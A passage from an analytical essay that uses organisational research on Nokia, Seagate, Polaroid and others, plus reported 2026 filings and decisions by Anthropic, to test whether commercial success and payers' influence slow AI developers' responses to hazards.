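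At triage, where staff sort reports by urgency, an analyst has 60 messages to get through before her shift ends, and her manager counts how many she closes. The researcher's report is one of them, and most of the others are easier to understand. It mentions the thefts in its fourth paragraph. The analyst can't reproduce the fault in the ten minutes she has, so she rates it medium.

A week later, the researcher's report reaches the engineers who maintain the assistant. It competes for their attention with a new version they have promised for Thursday. They spend an afternoon installing a filter that blocks the researcher's example. One engineer suspects that the weakness goes deeper and that a proper repair would take two months, but she would have to take two people off the release to find out.

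She persuades her director to raise it at the weekly executive meeting. The other items are a rival's new model, a computing contract and a large customer who may leave. Unlike the law firms' problem, each involves a sum of money and a deadline. The director, who must also explain why the release is late, gets four minutes at the end.

The executives can withdraw the assistant, restrict it or wait for more evidence. Waiting costs nothing this quarter and needs nobody's agreement. Ocasio expected firms to favour answers that their existing resources provide. This firm employs many people who write filters, but nobody whose job is to withdraw a product.

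A more conscientious analyst would have helped only at triage. A small change to a channel might have done more. If the form had included a question about whether anyone was being harmed, the thefts would have appeared in the first line at every later step. Ocasio argued that small contingencies like this can change how well a whole firm adapts.

### What growth adds

Growth can add steps between a report and a decision. The report in the example goes through four handovers, from the inbox to triage, then to the engineers, then to the executive meeting, and finally to a decision. If each handover passes on 80% of serious reports, independently of the others, about 41% lead to a decision (0.8⁴). Two more layers of management would add two handovers and reduce this to about 26% (0.8⁶).

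Growth can also crowd the executive meeting. Suppose executives discuss 12 items a week, chosen at random from 15 that staff propose, three of which concern hazards. Each item has an 80% chance of being discussed. If the firm triples in size and staff propose 45 items, nine of them about hazards, that chance drops to about 27%, but hazards still make up a fifth of what the executives discuss, on average. So growth alone makes any one hazard less likely to come up, but it doesn't reduce the share of attention that hazards receive, as premise 3 claims it does.

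As a developer grows, the share of attention it gives to risks falls only if attention to other matters grows faster. This would happen if executives judged importance relative to the firm's size. A fraud that costs its victims $10 million equals 10% of revenue at a developer with sales of $100 million, but 0.1% at one with sales of $10 billion, even though the victims lose the same amount.

A growing firm also hires more people who can pay attention. Jonaityte and Warglien note in *Attention and organizations* that researchers have long interpreted organisations as responses to the limits of human attention. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) warn against treating a firm's attention as a fixed quantity, since the firm can spread the work across people and channels, though its top executives' hours are much harder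 to expand.

In *The growth of the firm*, Joseph and Wilson (2018) offer a theory that distinguishes specialised attention, which a unit gives to its own subject, from integrated attention, which units share. They argue that the mix affects how a firm handles new issues, whether these begin with an outside event or managers are already looking for them. Attention patterns and formal structure can together cause tension between managers, which the firm sometimes relieves by creating a new unit. They illustrate the theory with a long period of growth at Motorola, the telecommunications equipment maker.

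If this is right, growth could help a developer notice danger. A firm of 50 people is unlikely to have a fraud team, while a firm of 5,000 can afford one. But somebody has to carry the team's findings to the people who decide on releases, who specialise in something else. The larger firm would then be better at noticing danger but slower to act on it. *The growth of the firm* gives examples rather than a statistical test, so it doesn't show how large either effect is.

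### Which outside events an industry notices

Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, studied what makes an industry pay attention to outside events. They examined the American chemical industry's attention to eight episodes in the history of environmental protection, arranged in four pairs of similar events. They measured the industry's attention by counting articles in *Chemical Week*, a trade journal, and outside attention by counting articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They also read the articles to see whom the industry and outsiders blamed.

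| Event | *Chemical Week*, first year | *New York Times*, first year | Did outsiders hold the chemical industry responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides (1962) | 10 | 21 | Yes |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on resources (1972) | 1 | 14 | Barely |
| Cuyahoga River fire (1969) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Love Canal waste dump (1978) | 10 | 35 | Yes |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill (1979) | 0 | 31 | No |
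| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (1989) | 2 | 124 | Only over the clean-up |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 3 | 31 | Partly |
| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 33 | Partly, and often favourably |

The physical size of an event was a poor guide to the attention it received. The *Burmah Agate* and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost the same amount of oil, 10.7 and 10.8 million gallons, but *Chemical Week* did not cover the *Burmah Agate*. General news coverage was not a reliable guide either. Across the eight events, its correlation with coverage in *Chemical Week* is about −.04. Without the *Exxon Valdez* it is about .46, which could easily be chance with only seven events.

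Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that blame mattered more. In Cleveland, oily waste on the Cuyahoga River burned for 24 minutes and damaged two railway bridges. The local paper treated the fire as an embarrassment to the city and named no company, and *Chemical Week* did not cover it. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, the Hooker company was the obvious villain because it had buried 21,800 tons of chemical waste there. Reporters then asked what other chemical firms had done with their waste.

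The chemical industry also took notice when its image was at risk, even if nobody was blaming it. *Chemical Week* covered the *Exxon Valdez* spill mainly because chemical companies made the dispersants for breaking up the oil, and their failure would have reflected badly on the companies.

Few events held the journal's attention for long. *Silent Spring* and Love Canal did, and in both cases outsiders challenged the industry's view of itself as a scientific enterprise that benefited people. After Love Canal, the journal started a monthly section on waste disposal. By contrast, the industry could dismiss the student protesters of 1970 as political, and its interest in the first Earth Day soon faded.

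Hoffman and Ocasio drew these hypotheses from eight cases and have not tested them on others. The evidence on concern about image is also partly circular, because they use the same articles to show the concern and to measure attention. The articles also reflect the attention of a trade journal's editors, which may differ from that of the executives who run the plants.

If the pattern holds for AI, a hazard will get less attention when the blame could fall on someone else. In the law firms' case, a journalist could blame the thieves, the lawyers' poor security or the company that sold them the assistant. Growth might then increase a developer's attention to danger, since a famous company is easier to blame. Hoffman and Ocasio proposed that events involving high-status organisations attract more attention from an industry. This is evidence against premise 3, but it is only limited reassurance,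 because blame usually comes after the harm, too late to serve as a warning.

### Nokia before and after the iPhone

The best-known study of attention inside a successful technology company is about Nokia, the Finnish phone maker. At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of all smartphones sold worldwide, and Apple's new iPhone had about 5% of the market. By 2010 Nokia's share had dropped to 34% and Apple's had risen to 16%. Nokia replaced its chief executive that year and later left the phone business.

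Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, wanted to know why Nokia, with so much money and talent, failed to produce a phone to match the iPhone. Between November 2012 and February 2014 they conducted 76 interviews, averaging about 80 minutes, with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and asked about particular meetings rather than general impressions. They also read nearly 1,000 articles and books about Nokia, and internal emails, slides and reports that some interviewees gave them.

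Nokia's executives had noticed the threat from the iPhone. They knew about it roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. When a market review showed that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this." A senior manager who worked closely with him said the chief executive brought up touch screens at every executive group meeting.

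Nokia's executives were also afraid. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would run on the operating system Apple had developed for its computers. Shareholders were a more immediate worry, since an executive who missed the quarterly targets could soon be out of a job. Nokia's own operating system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with, and its replacement was years away. Executives were reluctant to admit this in public because customers might stop buying Symbian phones. So they told middle managers to work faster, without telling them how serious the threat was.

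The middle managers had little fear of Apple. They seldom met customers, they heard their own executives play down the iPhone, and sales looked fine. One recalled that Nokia was selling so many phones with keyboards that some colleagues questioned why it should make touch-screen phones at all. This is the study's clearest sign that commercial success made people less alert to an outside threat, and it affected middle managers more than top managers.

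Middle managers feared their superiors. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganisations forced people to reapply for their jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers. Executives preferred subordinates who promised quick results. One software manager who said a schedule was impossible lost some of his responsibilities to people who said it could be done.

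As a result, bad news did not reach executives. Managers hid poor user-test results and built demonstrations that exaggerated progress. One manager described a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to the right so that it would look better to executives. Units that knew they would be late kept quiet, hoping another unit would admit a delay first. According to one executive, phones that came out a year or two late were always described in meetings as a month or two away. Executives therefore never started the larger repairs that would have taken six months. Nobody on the top team was a software expert, so they could not judge a prototype for themselves.

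### How far to trust the Nokia study

The interviewees were looking back at a famous failure, and fear of the boss is a convenient excuse for a middle manager who kept quiet. To check their explanation, Vuori and Huy showed it to 23 of the interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former Nokia managers and specifically invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, about 11%, and all but three of them confirmed the main findings. Documents from the time are better evidence. A Finnish news article reported in 2007 that fear was driving Nokia's staff to join unions, and a former employee wrote in 2008 of an "atmosphere of fear" at the company.

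People at Nokia were probably afraid and hid problems, but it's less certain that this cost the company its lead. The hot-tempered chairman had been chief executive from 1992 to 2006, while Nokia was rising to the top, so fear alone cannot explain the loss. Vuori and Huy can reply that the executives' ignorance of software mattered only once phones competed on software. They point to Steve Jobs, who also frightened his managers at Apple but knew the technology too well for them to mislead him. That comparison rests mostly on a biography of Jobs.

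Other accounts attribute Nokia's fall mainly to strategy or organisational design. Nokia chose to keep improving its own operating system, while Samsung adopted Google's Android and prospered. On this view, the plan itself was the mistake, and frank reports would have told executives sooner that it was failing. The market shares that Vuori and Huy reproduce offer some support. Between 2007 and 2010, Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%, while Nokia's fell from 38% to 29%. Motorola and Sony Ericsson didn't have Nokia's chairman, yet they lost proportionally more of their share, which suggests a shared cause.

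Organisational design may help explain why Nokia didn't modernise Symbian. Its five product units ran 40 to 50 phone programmes a year, and each unit wanted its own changes to Symbian, which left the software teams no time to modernise it. Brave middle managers might not have changed that. Vuori and Huy object that the software teams had direct contact with the executives, so a lack of channels can't be the whole explanation. Organisational design is also partly compatible with fear as an explanation. One executive said he wanted to believe the optimistic reports because the alternative to Nokia having its own software was to become only a hardware maker, which he found horrible.

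In a 2022 follow-up study, the same two researchers describe how Nokia's board later changed how its executives talked with one another. Boards can evidently repair an attention structure, but Nokia's did so after the company had lost its lead, when the need was hard to miss. The case doesn't show whether a board would do the same while sales are still rising.

Nokia fits premise 3 only in part. Rivals and quarterly sales did dominate the executives' attention, as the premise predicts, but the news they missed came from inside the company and was about its own abilities. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a safety team's discovery that a safeguard doesn't work. Outside reports of harm also have to travel up through the company, because they usually arrive at a support desk or security inbox several levels below the people who can stop a release. AI developers may have one advantage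 over Nokia because several are led by former researchers, who should be harder to fool with a demonstration.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

A theory of attention can explain almost anything after the event, because researchers can say that a firm's channels hid a danger if it reacted late, or revealed the danger if it reacted early. Ocasio saw his theory's ability to account for inertia, misguided change and successful adaptation as a strength, and he called its complexity "both a virtue and a weakness". Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles that draw on the theory and found that it had become a "passe-partout", or master key. They found that researchers used the parts that suited them and that few studied the situations in which people allocate attention, such as board meetings.

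Brielmaier and Friesl also think many findings about whole firms have other possible explanations. For example, some studies report that a more diverse top team changes what a firm attends to, which in turn affects its performance. But a firm that had already begun to shift its attention might have hired the diverse team for that reason.

The remedy is to describe the attention structure before anything happens. An observer could record today whether any executive at a developer is responsible for fraud against people who are not customers, whether such fraud is on the agenda of a regular meeting, and whether anyone counts the cases. The theory implies that developers with none of these will respond more slowly to the next wave of fraud than the others, and the theory is wrong about them if they respond just as fast.

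Measurement is another weakness. According to Joseph and colleagues, researchers mostly infer attention from texts, by counting words or using software to sort passages into topics, and still need better ways to identify what attention causes. *Attentional uniqueness and firm performance* (2025), for instance, applies topic modelling to the annual reports of 986 Japanese companies. Such methods make large samples possible, but what a company publishes can differ greatly from what its executives discuss. In 2007 Nokia's chief executive said publicly that nothing about the iPhone required the company to change its thinking, while privately he was pressing his managers about touch screens. A count of his public statements would have suggested that he was ignoring the threat. Anthropic's prospectus could mislead in the opposite direction if it lists dangers that the company's executives have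 barely discussed.

Executives may also notice a threat and fail to act on it effectively. Nokia's executives knew about the iPhone by 2006 and interpreted the threat correctly, but the company did not launch a high-end, touch-only phone to match it until October 2010. So even if Premise 3 is false and hazards get plenty of executives' time, a developer could still respond late.

Some evidence suggests that attention usually helps. Joseph and colleagues summarise a study by Mack, Cho and Yi of American banks between 2002 and 2010, which used the banks' accounts, loan records and transcripts of calls with investors. Banks whose top managers were focused and consistent in their attention responded better to the housing crisis, by cutting their exposure to property loans. Those managers were watching a danger to their own banks' money, but much of the loss from a misused AI model falls on people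 outside the firm that sells it.

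## Failed incumbents and the influence of those who pay

Executives who have noticed and understood a danger still need money, staff and time to deal with it. According to premise 4, the people who pay for a developer's growth reward release more than caution.

The premise draws on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Organisations don't produce everything they need, so they have to keep the support of outsiders who control the rest, and those outsiders can ask for something in return. An outsider's power depends on how important the resource is, how much say the outsider has over who gets it, and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere. A resource can be important even if the organisation spends little on it. Electricity may be a small part of an office's budget, but nobody there can work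 for long without it.

Dependence can also be mutual. A parts maker that sells 80% of its output to one car company can't easily threaten to stop deliveries, even if the car company has no other supplier. Managers can also resist pressure, for example by finding new suppliers or playing one demand off against another. So the theory implies only that managers can more easily ignore people the firm can do without, not that a firm does whatever its largest customer wants. A pensioner who has never bought anything from an AI developer, and who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud, starts with very little influence over the developer.

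### Disk drives that nobody had ordered

Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower used resource dependence to explain why leading makers of disk drives kept losing their lead. In *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (1996), they found that established firms led nearly every innovation that improved the drives their customers already bought, including some that were costly and difficult. They usually fell behind when the new product was a smaller drive, although these were fairly easy to build from existing parts.

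In 1981, a typical 8-inch drive for a minicomputer held 60 megabytes and cost about $3,000. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost about $2,000. A minicomputer maker that switched would have paid $200 per megabyte instead of $50 and got a slower drive. But for a company that built desktop computers, the smaller drive was cheaper per drive and fit inside the computer.

Established firms often had an early working version of the new technology. At Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, engineers built prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive by 1985. The marketing staff showed them to makers of desktop computers, who wanted more capacity and had no use for a smaller drive. Marketing then cut its sales forecast, and managers dropped the project. A new company, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. Seagate started selling its own in 1988, once smaller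 drives had become good enough to threaten its desktop business.

No customer had told Seagate to drop the project. Christensen and Bower's explanation relies on Bower's earlier research into how companies allocate money. Executives choose among proposals that middle managers have already decided to back, and a middle manager who backs a product nobody wants to buy can damage her career. Many proposals for such products are dropped before an executive sees them, so customers can influence a firm's spending without knowing there was a choice.

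Work on hazards often has no customer either. At an AI developer, a plan to spend two months finding out how thieves misuse an office assistant competes with a plan to add a feature that a large bank has requested. The parallel with small disk drives is imperfect, because a repair that protects people who aren't customers may never make money for anyone. Small drives eventually made money, which gave newcomers a reason to build them and Seagate a reason to catch up.

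### Polaroid, Firestone and the newspapers

Customers' influence doesn't explain every incumbent's failure. *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) blames executives' beliefs for the decline of Polaroid, which made instant cameras. Polaroid began work on digital imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 it was spending 42% of its research budget on digital and related technologies. Its engineers had a prototype high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but the company did not sell one until 1996, when dozens of firms were already selling digital cameras.

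Polaroid's executives had come to believe, through decades of success, that a camera company makes its money on film and should sell cameras cheaply to sell more of it. Nobody outside the company forced this belief on them. A digital camera uses no film, and when the digital team promised a gross margin of 38%, executives asked why they should want that when film earned 70%. They noticed the technology and funded it generously, but they misjudged what it would do to their business.

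Firestone, an American tyre maker, responded to a new technology, but in the wrong way. Sull (1999) found in *The Dynamics of Standing Still* that the company did more of what had made it successful when it faced foreign competition and the radial tyre, a longer-lasting design that Michelin had developed in France. According to his companion article, *Why Good Companies Go Bad*, Firestone invested nearly $400 million in radials but did not rethink how it made tyres. It also kept its old factories open, although drivers would need fewer tyres because radials lasted longer.

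Sull attributes this to managers' established ideas and values, the company's processes, and its long-standing ties to customers and employees. Paying customers were therefore only one influence among several. The board was also in a poor position to object. Executive committee members held most of its seats, the same man chaired both bodies through 1973, and the directors accepted most of the committee's recommendations without discussion.

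Firestone is unusual among these cases because its slow adjustment may have led to deaths as well as financial losses. In 1978 it recalled millions of its "500" radials, whose treads could separate at high speed, after crashes that had killed dozens of people.

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) helps explain how a firm can spend heavily and change little. Gilbert studied eight newspaper organisations as the internet began to threaten them. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what the firm spends money on, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how people work with that money. Executives who saw the internet as a threat overcame resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse. They spent large sums on online editions, but they also centralised decisions, experimented less and largely reproduced the printed paper online. Online units did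 better when they were separate from the newspaper and outsiders helped set them up.

| Case | Noticing | Interpreting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk drive makers | Early; some built prototypes | Right about existing customers, wrong about new ones | **Failed:** managers withheld money |
| Polaroid | Early, with heavy research spending | **Failed:** executives thought profit had to come from film | Late, as a result |
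| Firestone | In time to invest | Partly right: executives saw the need for radials | **Failed:** the money went into old ways of working |
| Newspapers | In time to invest | Saw a threat, but treated the web as another way to deliver the paper | **Failed:** routines hardened as spending rose |

Noticing the change was not the main problem in any of these cases, or for Nokia's executives when the iPhone appeared. Only the disk drive makers clearly support premise 4. Polaroid supports a related idea, that long success with one way of making money distorts how executives interpret anything that doesn't fit it. An AI developer could have a similar belief about what its success depends on. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Executives who believe this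 will tend to see a hazard as something to manage while they train the next model, and seldom as a reason not to train it.

Gilbert's distinction also helps outsiders judge AI developers. A frightened developer might double its safety budget within a month, which would show that its resources aren't rigid. But if the same people still approve releases on the same schedule using the same tests, its routines may still be rigid.

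### How much failed firms can prove

These cases are famous because the companies failed, and studying only failures makes the influence of customers look more harmful than it is. If a large customer talks a firm out of a new technology and the technology then fails, few people will write a case study about the customer's influence, and those who do would probably present it as a reason to listen to customers.

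Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's wider theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases from two of his books and asked industry experts whether each had four features: the incumbents were steadily improving their products, the improvements exceeded what customers needed, the incumbents were capable of responding, and the newcomers ruined them. Only seven cases had all four. The experts often named other causes, such as the cost of old commitments, many competitors or changing economies of scale.

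This result weakens Christensen's theory more than it weakens premise 4. A case might fail the test because products never exceeded customers' needs, which is irrelevant to premise 4. But the premise does depend on whether incumbents could have responded, because a firm that couldn't have built the new product did not fail by listening to its customers.

Christensen and Bower's disk drive study is less prone to this bias than a single case because it covers an entire industry. But failure was normal in that industry. Christensen counted about 17 makers in 1976, all but one of which had failed or sold out by 1995. Another 129 entered in those years, and 109 of them failed. That is about 94% of the older firms and 84% of the newcomers, though the older firms had more years in which to fail. Most of the newcomers had no established customers to hold them back, yet they mostly failed too. Better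 evidence for customer influence comes from firms like Seagate, where managers dropped a working product after customers showed no interest.

### Who pays an AI developer

Anthropic has disclosed the most detailed figures on what an AI developer owes and to whom, because it had to do so to sell shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also filed papers for a share sale in June 2026, but confidentially. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, which has other businesses to pay for its research.

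*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of this revenue comes without long-term commitments, and contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the customers who pay by usage supply an important resource and have great discretion over it.

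But they are also numerous. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. That many companies can't easily bargain together, so their influence comes from switching to a better or cheaper model. Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a weak period in its models' practical quality relative to rivals'. If that is right, customers can punish a developer within months for falling behind. They also care about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies' alarm at the cost of AI.

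Suppliers of computing power are fewer and harder to replace. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google and Amazon also provide capital. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Of the contract terms, this one most clearly supports premise 4, because it rewards growth. Amazon provides a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing power (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Because that credit depends on Amazon's own deliveries, it does not obviously reward Anthropic for haste.

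| Who pays | What they supply | What they reward | What limits their influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | About 80% of revenue | Better models, lower prices, reliable service | They are many and seldom act together |
| Google and Amazon | Computing power and capital | Heavy use of their computers and, for Google, revenue | They hold mainly non-voting shares and want to keep a huge customer |
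| Other landlords and chip suppliers | Data centres, chips, credit | Payment in full and on time | Their own borrowing depends on Anthropic's promise to pay |
| Public shareholders | Capital | A rising share price | The founders' votes and the trust |

The biggest limit on suppliers' power over a developer may be their own dependence on it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that its promise to pay allows the owners to finance the buildings and equipment. An owner who has borrowed against that promise would be reckless to bankrupt the tenant over a delayed model, but would be alarmed by a pause long enough to put the rent in doubt.

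Public shareholders can't outvote the founders and the trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. Shareholders could still have influence through the share price. When it falls, employees who own shares become poorer, and rivals can hire them away more easily. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can vote to overrule the trust. If employees saw a long pause as a threat to their savings, outside investors' opinion of the pause would matter in that vote, even though the investors can't take part in it.

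Outside AI, researchers have found more workplace injuries at American firms that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had been public for barely two weeks, too short a time for quarterly forecasts to have had much effect.

### What a delay costs

Fixed commitments make lost sales more expensive. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million and spends $60 million on computing, and a late release costs it 10% of its sales. If it pays only for the computing it uses, its bill also falls 10%, to $54 million, and its profit falls from $40 million to $36 million. If it has promised to pay $60 million regardless, its profit falls to $30 million, a loss two and a half times as large.

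Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. That is about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's rate of revenue. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and also that it expects its growth rate to decline. It warned that failure to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others and endanger its access to computing, according to Mills. Some of its debts will also grow if left unpaid. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, which cover the rent on chips, carry 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash, so the debt would double in about eight years if none of it were paid down.

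However, the headline figure exaggerates the immediate pressure. The payments are spread over up to 20 years, and Anthropic pays for cloud capacity only as suppliers deliver it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be terminated, and estimates that the firmer long-term contracts will cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. That would cover almost three years at this rate, though the company has other bills and the payments will rise. A firm with that much money can wait a few weeks, but it cannot count on being able to wait for years.

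A postponed training run also costs less than a postponed release, at least while computing is scarce. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on costly short-term computing. If Anthropic can move some machines from research to customers, postponing a training run might reduce that short-term spending. The reverse would be true if long-term capacity arrived faster than demand, because a pause would then leave the company paying for idle machines.

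SpaceX could worsen Anthropic's computing shortage by withdrawing capacity. Their agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one of the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this capacity could disappear before its replacements are ready. Computing suppliers therefore have power over Anthropic, but nothing in the published terms suggests that any of them has used it to demand a faster release.

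### How payers reacted to plans to slow down

The pledges of September 2026 came close to testing premise 4. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on one Saturday, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development and the principle of putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. If premise 4 is true, payers should have objected.

Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the two developers' pacing pledges had unsettled some of the startups that buy from them. This is perhaps because a startup that builds its product on somebody else's model gets a better product whenever the model improves, and may have promised its investors that this will happen. But unease is much weaker evidence than cancelled contracts, and startups may want new models more urgently than a bank or an insurer does.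 Hornstein also thought it unclear how the pledges would affect the developers' share sales, and noted that they had alerted more people, presumably including some customers, to the risks of AI.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The delay was at least six weeks. Anthropic also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

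Readers who replied to the announcement online were hostile. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its title from a reader who hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another thought the two companies were using public alarm to win federal protection from competitors. People who post angry replies are a poor sample of customers, and they control very little of the revenue.

The delay is a serious problem for a strong version of premise 4, because those who pay for Anthropic's growth evidently did not prevent it from acting. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself beyond allowing outside evaluators inside the company. A month later it did slow down, despite having new shareholders and commitments of almost $900 billion.

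A weaker version still holds, because the company chose a fairly cheap form of caution. It kept selling its existing models, and any revenue it loses by releasing a successor later is months away. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to require of every developer. Premise 4 would lead us to expect this gap, since a long wait costs a company less if its rivals must wait too. The gap is also consistent with an honest belief that a long wait by one company would achieve little.

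Anthropic had already suffered more from a dispute with a different customer, the US government. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The government punished Anthropic severely for its caution, and Anthropic accepted the punishment. Resource dependence may explain why. Anthropic's revenue kept growing without the government, so the government's business was useful but not critical. The episode is therefore a weak guide to what the company would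 do if most of its business customers demanded something unsafe.

Within about two weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that frontier AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed papers to go public. Stan treats this as a contradiction. The companies could reply that they can warn about an industry while competing in it. Either way, they had noticed the danger and warned about it, so any failure was in responding to it, as it was at Seagate. Unlike Seagate's managers, they may also have accepted the risk knowingly.

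### When strangers bear the harm

Seagate's slowness mainly hurt Seagate, and Polaroid's hurt Polaroid. Each company lost sales, which gave its executives a strong reason to change course, though it came late. An AI developer has less reason to change course when the victims are neither its customers nor its investors, and a simple calculation shows how much less. A developer that cares only about money will delay a release if

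s × q × H > C

where H is the size of the possible harm, q is how much the delay lowers its probability, s is the share of the harm that the developer itself would bear through lost business, damages and fines, and C is what the delay costs.

Suppose that delaying a model's release costs its developer $500 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion harm by five percentage points. The delay prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, twice its cost. But if the developer would bear only 20% of the harm, delaying saves it an expected $200 million, less than the delay costs, so it releases the model on time. It would wait only if its share were above 50%. Long-term commitments add to the problem by raising the cost of delay.

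For Seagate, s was close to 1, and its managers still moved late. If the people who pay can delay a firm's response to a threat to its own business, they should be able to delay its response to other people's losses at least as easily. This is the best argument for applying the lesson of the disk drives to AI, although Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows that executives don't care only about money.

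Securities law does little to raise s, because a prospectus is meant to inform potential investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes Anthropic for disclosing the risks to investors at length but writing little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly unfair, since Anthropic's lawyers were completing a form designed for investors, and the filing does mention catastrophe for humanity. But the filing's emphasis shows that a company that needs investors' money must keep those investors informed.

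Premise 4 is weakest when the people harmed are paying customers. If an office assistant leaks law firms' private documents, those firms can leave with almost no notice, and others that hear of the leak may leave too. The short contracts that make Anthropic anxious to grow also let customers punish carelessness quickly. Pressure from customers should therefore make developers more cautious about leaks, outages and errors in the customers' work, but do much less about frauds against pensioners. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers respond faster to hazards that harm their customers than to those that harm other people, but dated complaint records would make it possible to check.

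People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer even if they never bought it, and the prospect of large damages raises s before any harm happens. But lawsuits are slow, and it can be hard to prove that a particular model caused a particular loss. Insurers could act sooner by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. For moderate harms, lawsuits and insurers could together give a developer that ignores warnings a good reason to heed them.

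They can do much less about the largest harms. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so if its models contributed to a disaster that cost $20 trillion, its owners would bear less than 9% of the loss even if their shares became worthless.

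## Why uneventful releases are mistaken for proof of safety

According to Premise 5, people at an AI developer take a run of releases without a visible disaster as proof that their safeguards work. But a developer can have either a clean safety record or good sales without the other. Staff at a developer with poor sales could make the same mistake, so the premise supports the conclusion only if commercial success makes the mistake more likely or more serious.

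The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. NASA, the US space agency, had launched shuttles 24 times before then without losing one. The case can show how a clean record affects judgement, but not how rising revenue does, because NASA was short of money after Congress and the White House cut its budget.

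### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

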